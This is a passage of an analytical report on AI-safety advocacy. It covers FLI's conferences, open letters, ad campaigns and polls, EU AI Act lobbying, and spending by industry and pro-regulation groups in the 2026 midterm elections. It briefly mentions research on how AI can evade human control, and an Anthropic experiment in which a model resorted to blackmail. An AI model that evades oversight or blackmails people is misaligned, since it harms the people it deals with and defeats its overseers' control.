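Cluster munitions are a clearer case. In 2011 the United States backed a CCW protocol that would have banned those made before 1980. About fifty governments, encouraged by campaigners, rejected it because it would have given legal cover to newer cluster munitions that the 2008 treaty already banned. As a result, the countries with the largest stockpiles escaped even modest limits. But the governments that rejected the protocol had a strong treaty to protect. No such treaty exists for autonomous weapons, so campaigners have less to lose from a modest agreement.

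A sensible position would be to keep demanding a treaty and judge each smaller proposal by its content. Guidelines on testing weapons before use could save lives while the talks continue. But a later ban would be harder to achieve if guidelines accepted weapons that seek out and attack people as long as armies completed the required paperwork.

### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

Under the November decision, any CCW member can still veto a binding instrument when the experts report in 2028. By then, armies will have had two more years to buy the weapons. The main opponents show little sign of changing their minds. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference.

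Leaving immediately would be risky, though. A government has to host the negotiations, as Canada and Norway did, and put up with American displeasure. Campaigners can encourage a government to host, but they can't do it themselves. The governments that gave way in Geneva because they feared going home with nothing may not be ready to take that on.

The effect of a treaty outside the CCW would depend largely on who joined. If France, Germany and Italy did, it would bind countries with large arms industries. A treaty among governments that don't make the weapons could influence those that do only through stigma, which has not yet led any nuclear-armed state to disarm. Two more years of talks in Geneva would be worthwhile if they led the large European countries to support a binding text, even one that Russia then blocked.

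The most promising plan is probably to finish the text in the CCW while preparing to take it to the General Assembly in 2028, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did in 2013. Stop Killer Robots told governments in August that the choice of forum mattered less than getting started. A credible threat to leave would make the veto less useful to Russia, because blocking the text in Geneva would lead to a vote in New York. The threat would be credible only if governments announced well before 2028 that they were willing to leave. The number that make that announcement will be a better guide to the treaty's prospects than the 130 that support one in principle.

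## Conferences as a tool

Campaigners had little say in Geneva. At a conference of their own, they can choose the guests and the agenda.

A conference can help researchers discover that they share a concern, which a report is unlikely to do. Suppose thirty AI researchers all worry about where their field is heading, but each thinks the others would laugh. A weekend of private conversation might show them that they agree, and the worry would then become a respectable subject. Participants can also agree on a joint text at the conference, and donors can meet the people who would spend their money.

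Organisers hold these meetings for different reasons:

- **Building a research field.** The guests are mostly researchers and funders, and the organisers hope for new projects, papers and recruits. The workshops that FLI paid for at the Federation of American Scientists belong here.
- **Building a political coalition.** The guests lead groups with members or voters behind them, and the organisers want a joint demand that politicians will find hard to ignore.
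- **Working beside diplomatic talks.** Campaigners meet in the same city as the diplomats, agree on what to ask for and then go and ask for it.

### Puerto Rico, 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first big conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, when it was ten months old and run by volunteers. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the aim was to bring people who build AI together with experts in economics, law and ethics, and to find promising research directions. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Elon Musk, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich and all three founders of DeepMind among the guests.

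FLI kept the conference secret until it was over, invited no journalists, and didn't let anyone share a guest's remarks without permission. The privacy probably made people more candid, because in 2015 a professor who expressed worry about superhuman AI risked sounding like a crank.

The meeting produced an open letter that called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and linked to a list of research priorities. Many prominent machine-learning researchers signed it. Signing was easy because the letter didn't call for anyone to stop doing anything, unlike the one on autonomous weapons that FLI released that July.

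Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for research, and FLI set aside $6 million of it for a first round of grants. Nearly 300 applicants competed. Open Philanthropy expected more good proposals than the money could fund, so it added $1,186,000. In total, about $7.2 million went to 37 projects, an average of roughly $194,000. FLI announced the programme on 1 July 2015, less than six months after the conference.

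Three of the projects tried to get AI systems to learn people's preferences from their behavior. Others studied how an AI system could explain its decisions, how AI would affect the economy, and how to keep weapons under "meaningful human control", a phrase campaigners were already using in Geneva.

### What would have happened anyway

The letter probably depended more on the conference than on anything else. FLI was almost unknown, so it would have struggled to get the same signatures by email. But interest in the subject was already rising. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014, and Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell had warned about the same danger in a newspaper article that year. Researchers would quite likely have produced a similar letter within a few years.

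Musk was already worried about AI before the conference. He had said publicly in August 2014 that it might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so he might well have given money to something anyway. The conference seems to have influenced what he funded, which was mostly academic research. His concern could just as easily lead him to build AI as to study its risks, since he helped to found OpenAI in December 2015.

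The evidence about the grants is much better because Open Philanthropy reviewed them afterward. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) sorts many of the projects by how useful they looked and whether they needed the money.

| Projects | Open Philanthropy's view in 2017 |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 others | Promising, and unlikely to have happened without this round |
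| 6 on policy and strategy | Somewhat likely that at least some would have happened anyway |
| 8 by people in effective altruism | Somewhat likely that they would have done similar work anyway |
| 2 on teaching people to reason better | Likely to be valuable |

The staff's judgements suggest that the round was decisive for at least nine projects and made little difference to about eight, but the staff hadn't studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgements.

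Open Philanthropy's contribution is easier to isolate. About eight of the 37 projects were below the cut-off when it decided to give, though FLI might have kept some of them by trimming other grants. After a year, six of the eight were going fairly well. Open Philanthropy's adviser Dario Amodei also sat on the review panel and argued that eleven proposals deserved a second look. Ten advanced and four won grants, probably because of him.

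By 2017 FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers by the grantees and 87 workshops they had organised or attended. Some of this work would have been done anyway under another name. Open Philanthropy had become more worried about researchers who apply the label "AI safety" to work they were already going to do.

The most interesting indirect effect was on the National Science Foundation, which funds a large share of American academic research. One of its programme directors contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell persuaded the agency to include similar language in a call for proposals. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link to a military research programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence.

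The haste caused problems. FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several applicants considered withdrawing because the paperwork seemed excessive for so little money. Some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why the winners included so little on deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems.

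FLI staff reviewed these assessments before publication, and a funder has some reason to think well of its own grants. Still, Open Philanthropy publicly complained that FLI had made the pool of very strong proposals sound bigger than it was, and the staff member who spent the most time on the round doubted that it had been worth his time. Open Philanthropy, which had sent people to the conference, was more positive about the event itself. It thought that prominent guests with no previous interest in AI safety had attended and that many of them left taking the subject more seriously.

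The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a decade in which wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. This produced trained people who went to work in universities, think tanks, the federal government and the AI companies. Amodei, for example, now runs Anthropic. Someone who thinks safety-minded staff make the companies less dangerous will call this field-building a success, but MIRI has less reason to, because it wants the companies to stop.

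### Asilomar, 2017

Two years later FLI organised a follow-up conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Biologists had met at the same conference centre in 1975 to agree on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA, an event well known to people who work on the ethics of new technologies.

This time FLI wanted the conference to produce a list of principles. Its staff collected ideas from existing reports on AI and society, drafted a list and sent it to the guests for comment before they arrived. At the conference, small groups argued over the wording and proposed changes. FLI then surveyed everyone and kept only the principles that at least 90% of attendees supported.

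Some of the remaining 23 principles covered research, such as cooperation between teams to avoid cutting corners on safety. Others concerned values such as privacy and human control, and a few dealt with the far future, including strict controls on AI systems that improve themselves. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) counts more than 100 guests and lists Musk, Hawking, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind among those who signed or endorsed the principles. All three founders of CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, attended, including Jaan Tallinn of FLI (CSER, 2017).

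A 90% threshold makes it easy to say that the field agrees, but it lets eleven guests out of a hundred remove anything they dislike. A company could sign most of the principles that survived without changing its plans. Nobody was responsible for checking whether signatories followed them, and most are too general to check. For example, it's hard to say what would prove that a company had broken a promise to share prosperity broadly.

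The principle on racing is specific enough to test, and the companies have done badly on it. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that got close to human-level AI first, which is in the spirit of Asilomar. But OpenAI, Google and the others have kept competing hard. Anthony Aguirre of FLI told Nguyen that his former colleagues now head corporations that are trying to reach artificial general intelligence before their rivals, and that they put shareholders before safety. Aguirre campaigns against these companies, so he isn't a neutral witness, but few people would deny that they are racing.

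Another principle opposed an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Google, which owns DeepMind, has since dropped its own rule against using AI for weapons. The companies have followed the call for safety research more closely, and the largest all employ safety researchers. They would have had commercial reasons to do so even without the principles, because customers don't want unreliable products.

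The 1975 biologists did better, probably because of enforcement rather than better principles. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of their research, turned their recommendations into rules the next year, and a biologist who ignored the rules could lose a grant. In 2017 the leading AI companies had their own money, and no public funder could put similar pressure on them.

### New Orleans, 2026

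By 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had given up on getting AI companies to restrain themselves, and it invited a completely different group to a meeting. About 90 guests came to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. Nguyen dates the meeting to early January, but the organisers' event site, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (FLI, 2026), gives 26 to 28 January, which is more likely to be right.

Church leaders, conservative academics and trade unionists attended together. The Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Progressive Democrats of America, Steve Bannon's show *War Room* and groups run by bereaved parents all appear on the event's website. Max Tegmark had sent out invitations after trying the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan.

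FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, told Nguyen that this was deliberate because, in her experience, companies' interests end up dominating any meeting they attend. FLI's choice of whom it did invite makes sense given research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety. The foundation found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, below lost jobs and damaged relationships. An organisation that wants a mass movement against superintelligence therefore needs allies who care about jobs and children.

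The guests didn't know who else was coming until they walked in. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The secrecy protected guests such as union officials, who would have had to explain themselves if they were seen planning a campaign with Bannon's colleagues. Keeping the guest list secret also meant that nobody could refuse to come because of who else was invited.

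Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, FLI's press release, says that the coalition wrote the text in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. FLI wrote the preamble. The least popular principle still got the approval of 94% of the guests. FLI published the result on 4 March, and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles under five headings:

- **Keeping humans in charge.** Nobody should develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Powerful systems need an off-switch.
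- **Avoiding concentration of power.** There should be no AI monopolies and no government bailouts for AI companies.
- **Protecting the human experience.** Companies must test chatbots before release for harms such as making users more suicidal, and must not exploit children's emotional attachment.
- **Human agency and liberty.** AI systems must not become legal persons, and people should control their own data.
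- **Responsibility and accountability for AI companies.** Executives should face criminal penalties if they are responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children.

Most guests could find their own cause in the list. A parents' group that signs because of the chatbots also endorses a ban on superintelligence, which is what FLI wants most. FLI in turn supports demands about children and jobs that it might not have prioritized ten years ago.

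Aguirre told Nguyen that the declaration was not an attempt to redo Asilomar, but its principles on human control, shared prosperity and finding out why an AI system caused harm are close to the 2017 wording. The new declaration adds that it should also be possible to find out who is responsible.

The number of signatories grew from just over a hundred people at launch to 908 people and 313 organisations. They include Mustafa Suleyman, who was in Puerto Rico as a founder of DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft's AI division. The campaigning group Ekō is collecting signatures from the public through *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026) and hopes for a million. FLI was also spending up to $8 million on advertising with a similar message.

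More than 50 organisations launched a permanent body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, on 15 September 2026 (Project Liberty, *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI*, 2026). Aguirre co-founded it, and its executive director had been a guest at the New Orleans meeting, so the meeting very probably helped to create it. The coalition plans to coordinate policy work, design safer AI systems, test campaign messages, create demand for better products, and work with countries other than the United States and China. Its steering committee consists of FLI, the Montreal research institute Mila, Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact and Project Liberty, and includes no church or trade union.

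It's too early to say whether any of this will change a law. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers and helped with the drafting, thinks legislators can resist her union alone but would be nervous if it came with other unions, religious groups and some conservatives. That sounds right, but the groups would have to lobby together, which takes much more effort than signing. As a charity, FLI can't campaign for candidates, so it can't punish a legislator who ignores the declaration.

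### ICAN's forum in New York

ICAN has much less need to bring in new kinds of people because its hundreds of partners already agree on what they want. In March 2025 it gathered more than 350 campaigners from 38 countries at Riverside Church in New York, just before the third meeting of the TPNW's parties. More than 1,000 people then took part in over a hundred meetings and events that week.

At the conference, campaigners can meet diplomats they would otherwise need dozens of trips to see, and survivors of nuclear tests can speak to governments directly. Members of parliament from 12 countries also met that week and wrote a statement rejecting nuclear deterrence, which Hinamoeura Morgant-Cross, from Tahiti, brought into the official proceedings.

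ICAN called the treaty meeting "hugely successful" in mobilising civil society. The parties adopted a declaration that criticised deterrence, but they would probably have done so without the campaigners' forum, since they had all joined a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The forum more plausibly helped the campaigners themselves. Many of them work in tiny organisations, and a few days with 350 like-minded people may motivate them to continue for another year.

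At least 75 of the 113 countries where ICAN has partners had nobody at the forum. Flight costs and visa problems probably kept many people away. Such a gathering also depends on diplomats being willing to talk, as campaigners found in Geneva in November 2026.

### Who agreed to what

An organizer that chooses every attendee can largely determine what a conference agrees on. Of roughly 100 people with profiles on the New Orleans event site, 12 worked for FLI and about 30 more came from groups that already worked on AI policy or safety. In a poll that FLI ran with Tavern Research, 69% of voters supported the least popular principle, compared with 94% at the conference.

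FLI could reply that it was building an alliance, and that it is fairly unusual for people who disagree about abortion, taxes and Donald Trump to agree about anything. That is a good answer as far as politicians are concerned, but the Puerto Rico conference changed the minds of some people who could act on it directly. AI executives weren't at the New Orleans conference, so it couldn't change theirs.

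The complaint that joint texts are vague is true of some clauses but not others. "AI monopolies must be avoided" could mean breaking up Google or taking no action. The clauses on criminal penalties for executives and a ban on legal personhood for AI are much clearer, and a legislator could draft a bill from either. But signatories may not have accepted every clause, because the wording on the event site is that they agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the main American union federation, signed with a separate statement in which it supported the spirit of the declaration, asked for stronger labour rights and warned against treating AI as inevitable. The federation itself didn't sign.

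A statement has to be somewhat vague for both Bannon and a teachers' union to support it, and they can work out the details later. The risk is that this never happens. Nobody turned the Asilomar conference's principles into rules with penalties for breaking them.

Closed meetings also raise a question about legitimacy. FLI chose the guests, wrote the preamble and then presented the result as the principles of a growing popular movement, although that movement had not elected any representatives. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 let journalists attend on condition that they wrote nothing until the meeting ended.

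In FLI's defence, the declaration binds nobody, its full text is public, and the leaders who signed have to answer to their own members. Joe Allen, a former *War Room* correspondent who attended, told the other guests that a statement can only inspire a movement like this, because nobody can engineer one. Javorsky offers the poll of 1,004 likely voters as a check on whether ordinary people agree. In it, 80% wanted humans in charge with strong oversight and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI.

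Opponents wouldn't describe their own position that way. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House say FLI's efforts would slow innovation and help China win the AI race. A question that mentioned China would have been a harder test. FLI could also publish who paid for the New Orleans meeting and how the guests voted on each principle, without revealing what any of them said.

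## Open letters, advertising and lobbying on AI

Only governments and AI companies can carry out a declaration like the one from New Orleans. Groups that worry about AI have tried to persuade the few thousand researchers, executives and officials who make the decisions. They have also tried to persuade voters, so that politicians act for fear of losing their seats.

Persuading insiders is fairly cheap, and an interested official will listen to a complicated proposal. But the official has to want to act, and a company with more lobbyists can visit the same office the next day. Voters are harder to ignore, but they are expensive to reach and have their own views about what is wrong with AI, so a group that depends on them may end up campaigning for something other than its original goal.

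Most of these groups focused on insiders until 2023. The simplest reason they changed is that the companies kept building more powerful models regardless of what the experts signed. Some campaigners also thought a lack of research was no longer the main obstacle. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and founded the non-profit Palisade Research, decided there was plenty of research on how AI can evade human control but too few people explaining it to the public.

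In May 2025 technology companies promoted a clause in the federal budget bill that would have barred American states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to one. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, treats the clause as the turning point because it provoked consumer groups, antitrust campaigners and worried AI engineers into forming a coalition.

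Some groups may also appeal to the public because they find it easier to convince than AI experts. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in universities and companies see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Experts are divided, though. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for work that underlies today's AI, have both signed FLI's most demanding statement.

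### The six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, FLI published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signatories asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

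Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, which drew more than 30,000 signatures in total, according to Dawn. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little.

No major lab announced a pause. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reports that Silicon Valley didn't heed the call for one, and Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in April 2023 that his company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so OpenAI may have met part of the demand unintentionally.

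Politicians were more receptive to the letter. That April, twelve members of the European Parliament who worked on the EU's AI law answered with a letter of their own. They disagreed with FLI's more alarmist passages but shared some of the concern, and they asked for an international summit. Britain held one in November. ChatGPT had been out for four months when FLI published its letter, so politicians would have taken up AI anyway. FLI probably led them to do so somewhat sooner and to pay more attention to the extreme risks.

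### Do such letters distract from present harms?

In its letter, FLI cited a well-known paper on the dangers of language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Within days, the four objected to how FLI had used it. They argued that the signatories worried about imaginary future minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. A senator who has one hour for AI and spends it on extinction has no time left to ask about software that wrongly denies benefit claims.

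FLI replied in an FAQ about the letter that it was concerned about larger dangers but also took discrimination, misinformation and AI's effects on workers seriously.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, later tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from immediate harms, in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This supports FLI as far as the public is concerned. But the experiments didn't cover legislators and funders, and the critics were at least as worried about distracting them, because their time and money are limited.

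Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, made a newer version of the complaint to The Philadelphia Inquirer in 2026. She thinks that money for opposing AI camps has polarised the field, so that policymakers either embrace "AI safety" or push back against it, and that civil rights need more attention. Her organisation nevertheless endorsed FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose clauses on liability and privacy address some of the harms critics raised in 2023.

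### One sentence on superintelligence

In FLI's one-sentence statement of 22 October 2025, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and the public firmly supports building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

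The prominent signatories, meant mainly to show a range of backgrounds, include Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am, the Pope's adviser on AI, and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that organised a short statement on extinction risk in 2023, reported over 50,000 signatures soon after the launch. The Future of Life Institute later counted more than 65,000.

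In 2023 FLI named a technical threshold and a length of time, so anyone could see by October of that year that the labs hadn't complied. It would be much harder to show that anyone had failed to comply with the 2025 statement, which has no date or method of enforcement and doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, criticised it for these omissions and thought a moratorium would be very difficult to implement. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people work out the details of a policy after a statement has shown that many others want one.

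Alexander is right that a politician is more likely to ask for a draft law after seeing that generals and bishops want one. But the demand's vagueness also hides disagreements among the signatories. Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, while FLI's headline called it a prohibition.

The government was unmoved. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from FLI, noted in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* that the director of the White House science office had recently dismissed existential risk from AI. CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* gives the usual objection from industry and officials that the worries are unwarranted and that pauses hurt innovation and growth.

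### "Protect What's Human"

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used to advertise to very small audiences. In 2024 it paid for a full-page advertisement addressed only to Governor Gavin Newsom of California (Future of Life Institute, 2024). The advertisement urged him to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes, but he vetoed it.

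On 9 February 2026 FLI started advertising to millions of people on television, streaming services and websites. Hardin (2026) says in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that the campaign could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. FLI budgeted $1.2 million for North Carolina, or about 11 cents per resident.

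FLI said it chose these states because several were considering new AI laws, large majorities in all five already wanted regulation, and AI was already affecting their economies. The last reason would apply to most of the country. The Senate races may have been another reason. All five states elected a senator in November 2026, and in four of them the sitting senator was retiring. Advertisements there could make the candidates expect questions about AI.

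FLI advertised in states where most people already agreed with it, and the advertisements were meant to turn a mild preference into a demand. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, told Cardinal & Pine (2026), a North Carolina news site, that the public has "to demand change from the government".

"Hands" shows farmers and carpenters at work, and its narrator says that hands built America and that tools never replaced the people who held them. "Wisdom" is about childhood. In *'Protect what's human'*, Combs quotes a narrator asking whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us". Megan Garcia, who sued an AI company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, endorsed the campaign. The lines that Combs and FLI quote are about work and children, not extinction or superintelligence.

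FLI doesn't appear to have published any measurement of its advertisements' effect. It could have polled people in the five states and in five similar ones before and after the advertisements ran, which would have cost little compared with the airtime. Michigan elected a senator who favours a pause in AI development, Abdul El-Sayed, but nobody has shown that the advertisements won him any votes, and Democrats did well across the country that day.

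### What the polls can tell

Ten days after the campaign began, FLI surveyed 1,004 likely voters online. The pollsters weighted the answers by age, race, gender, education, 2024 vote and performance on attention checks, such as questions about politicians who don't exist. FLI reports a margin of error of 4.7 points, compared with about 3.1 points for a simple random sample of the same size. After weighting, the poll was therefore about as precise as a random sample of 435 people. This loss of precision hardly matters for the headline result, which was 80% to 10%.

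The wording matters much more. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) describes the two visions that voters had to choose between:

- **Statement A (80%):** AI serves people and doesn't replace them. Humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrated power, children and relationships have protection, privacy rights are strong, and companies answer for harm.
- **Statement B (10%):** AI progress moves fast and avoids heavy rules. Safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works.

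Statement A combines half a dozen popular things and mentions no drawbacks. Somebody who cares only about children's safety has to choose all of them, and FLI can then count that person as a supporter of strict oversight. Statement B lists the methods of fast development but none of the benefits its supporters expect, such as new medicines. There was also no option for people who want some rules but worry about having too many.

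On superintelligence, FLI gave people a single statement instead of a pair, and asked whether they agreed that governments should prohibit it until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. In response, 69% agreed and 9% disagreed. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements in surveys, and disagreeing with this one meant favouring going ahead without a scientific consensus. The other 22% took neither side, about twice the share for the two visions, which suggests that a fair number of voters have no settled view on superintelligence.

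FLI has also overstated its poll results. In its October 2025 poll, 5% supported unregulated development, and Max Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", a figure that includes everyone who was unsure. According to Transformer, 30% of adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34% thought it should be developed only after it was shown to be safe and controllable. Together they make up 64%, a large majority but far less than 95%.

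Independent polls still show similar support for AI rules. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. FLI's question, which mentioned no drawback, got the same percentage.

Public support for a ban on superintelligence is compatible with the Seismic Foundation's finding that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, because a voter can agree with a ban when a pollster brings it up and then not think about it for a year. A candidate for Congress describes this mixture in The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*. Voters mostly asked about children's addiction to screens, scams on elderly parents and jobs, although one watermelon grower brought up "rogue bots" that might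 kill everybody. For politicians, the Seismic Foundation's ranking is probably the better guide to which issue could lose them an election.

### Lobbying in Brussels and Florida

FLI's biggest lobbying success seems to have come from the older method. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted AI systems by use, so a program that screens job applicants would be high-risk but a spam filter would not. A general-purpose model, which can do both, had no obvious place in this scheme.

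In its comments on the draft that summer, FLI's small Brussels team pointed out the gap. It argued that the developer of a large model could escape the rules and leave the legal duties to the smaller European firms that built products on the model but couldn't inspect it or fix its faults. This was a clever argument to use in Brussels, because even officials with no interest in superintelligence cared about small European businesses.

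EU member states mentioned general-purpose AI in a compromise text of the AI Act in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. The European Parliament added duties for the developers of such models in 2023. Late that year, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, partly to protect their own AI companies, but the negotiators kept the binding rules.

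Under the final law, developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

FLI made specific requests early, and the law ended up close to them. But academics and other campaigners wanted similar changes, and ChatGPT would have forced legislators to deal with such models anyway. FLI's contribution was probably that legislators already had a text when ChatGPT arrived, so they could strengthen a clause instead of starting from nothing.

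In Florida, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) drew on parents' worries about AI companion apps. Governor Ron DeSantis told state agencies in March 2026 to work with FLI on protecting families from these apps, according to the institute's *Media room*. The partners agreed to produce a training course for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm. These measures could help people in trouble, but they don't limit what AI companies may build. They came quickly because the governor could order them without a vote.

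### PauseAI and ControlAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to campaign for an international pause on the most powerful general AI systems. It relies on volunteers, who hold legal, peaceful protests outside AI companies and write to their own political representatives. After it protested against Google DeepMind in London, 60 British parliamentarians signed its open letter accusing the company of breaking a safety promise. So PauseAI can get politicians' attention with very little money, but it lacks FLI's range because it has no large grant budget and can't buy television campaigns.

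ControlAI, a British non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti, also wants governments to prevent superintelligence, but puts more effort into meeting legislators one at a time. It briefs them in private and gives their constituents reasons to write to them. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

ControlAI reaches those constituents mostly through other people's videos. The videos on its own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. FLI has copied the idea on a larger scale, funding 30 projects and planning to spend $100,000 a month.

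Paying creators brings problems that a full-page advertisement doesn't have. The creators may not believe the message. Hank Green, who hosts SciShow, said he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us". Creators also compete for clicks, which could damage trust in the movement's account of the evidence. Drew Spartz told an audience in Berkeley that his video about an Anthropic experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's paper. It then got 10 million views.

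FLI, PauseAI and ControlAI all endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Of the three, FLI is the most willing to give its main demand less prominence. PauseAI and ControlAI emphasize the danger of advanced AI first and accept that some people will find this strange. As a result, they have fewer supporters, but it is clearer what those supporters want.

### The industry's money

The AI industry, unlike FLI, can spend money on elections. It does this mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future (2025) says it wants a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework", which in practice means light federal rules in place of stricter state ones. Meta has set up a separate super PAC to fight state regulation.

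Public First, a rival network, supports candidates who want stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by the network's main committee. The results below are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| 2026 midterm elections | Leading the Future | Public First |
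|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

ynet gives lower totals, $27.9 million for the industry's supporters and $44.4 million for supporters of regulation, but has the same side ahead. Leading the Future won a higher share of its races mostly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. A donation to somebody who is going to win anyway buys access, and access is worth more to a group that wants to stop a law than to one that wants to pass it. Its spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

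The hardest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's RAISE Act. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* says his bill required large AI companies to publish safety protocols, report serious incidents to the state, and make sure their models didn't create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating a weaker version. The legislature settled the final text in 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027.

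When Bores ran for Congress, Leading the Future made him its first target. Weigel (2025) thought in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the attack had backfired because it made a little-known candidate famous. But Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him, as much as FLI's spending ceiling for five states, and Public First had spent $15 million for him.

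The side with nearly twice the money lost, so it is hard to argue that money decided the race. The winning group also lost future donations. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. Bores's law is still on the books, but his defeat may have frightened legislators in other states who were thinking of writing one like it.

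The industry's advertisements avoid AI policy about as carefully as FLI's do. Gold notes that one for a Texas candidate called him a "Trump conservative" and mentioned beating China but not AI. Presumably both sides have learned from research that voters don't respond much to arguments about AI policy itself.

Public First helps elect people who support the laws the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wants, but much of its money comes from Anthropic, whose donations FLI refuses. In November 2026, FLI publicised a statement condemning Anthropic for a "reckless race" towards AI that can build itself. Legislators elected with Public First's help may be willing to regulate chatbots and require safety reports, but less willing to support a ban that would end its largest donor's main business.

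### Can parents, workers and churches carry a ban on superintelligence?

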